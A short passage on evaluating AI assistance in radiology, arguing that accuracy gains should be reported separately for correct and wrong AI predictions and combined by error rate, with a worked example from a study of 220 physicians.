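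How often radiologists follow the model would be a poor main outcome. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated-use study of lung nodules on CT, hypothesised that radiologists would use AI recommendations more often when they could see the reasoning. That would be an improvement only if the additional recommendations they followed were correct. Researchers should instead report the change in accuracy separately for correct and wrong predictions, and then combine the two for a given error rate $e$:

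$$\Delta = (1-e)\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + e\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the experiment with 220 physicians, physicians were 7.5 points more accurate with boxes than with typical examples when the AI's advice was correct, and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases, using boxes instead of typical examples would raise overall accuracy by 0.9 × 7.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 6.5 points. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers, a hospital could reasonably give much more weight to the 2.5-point loss.
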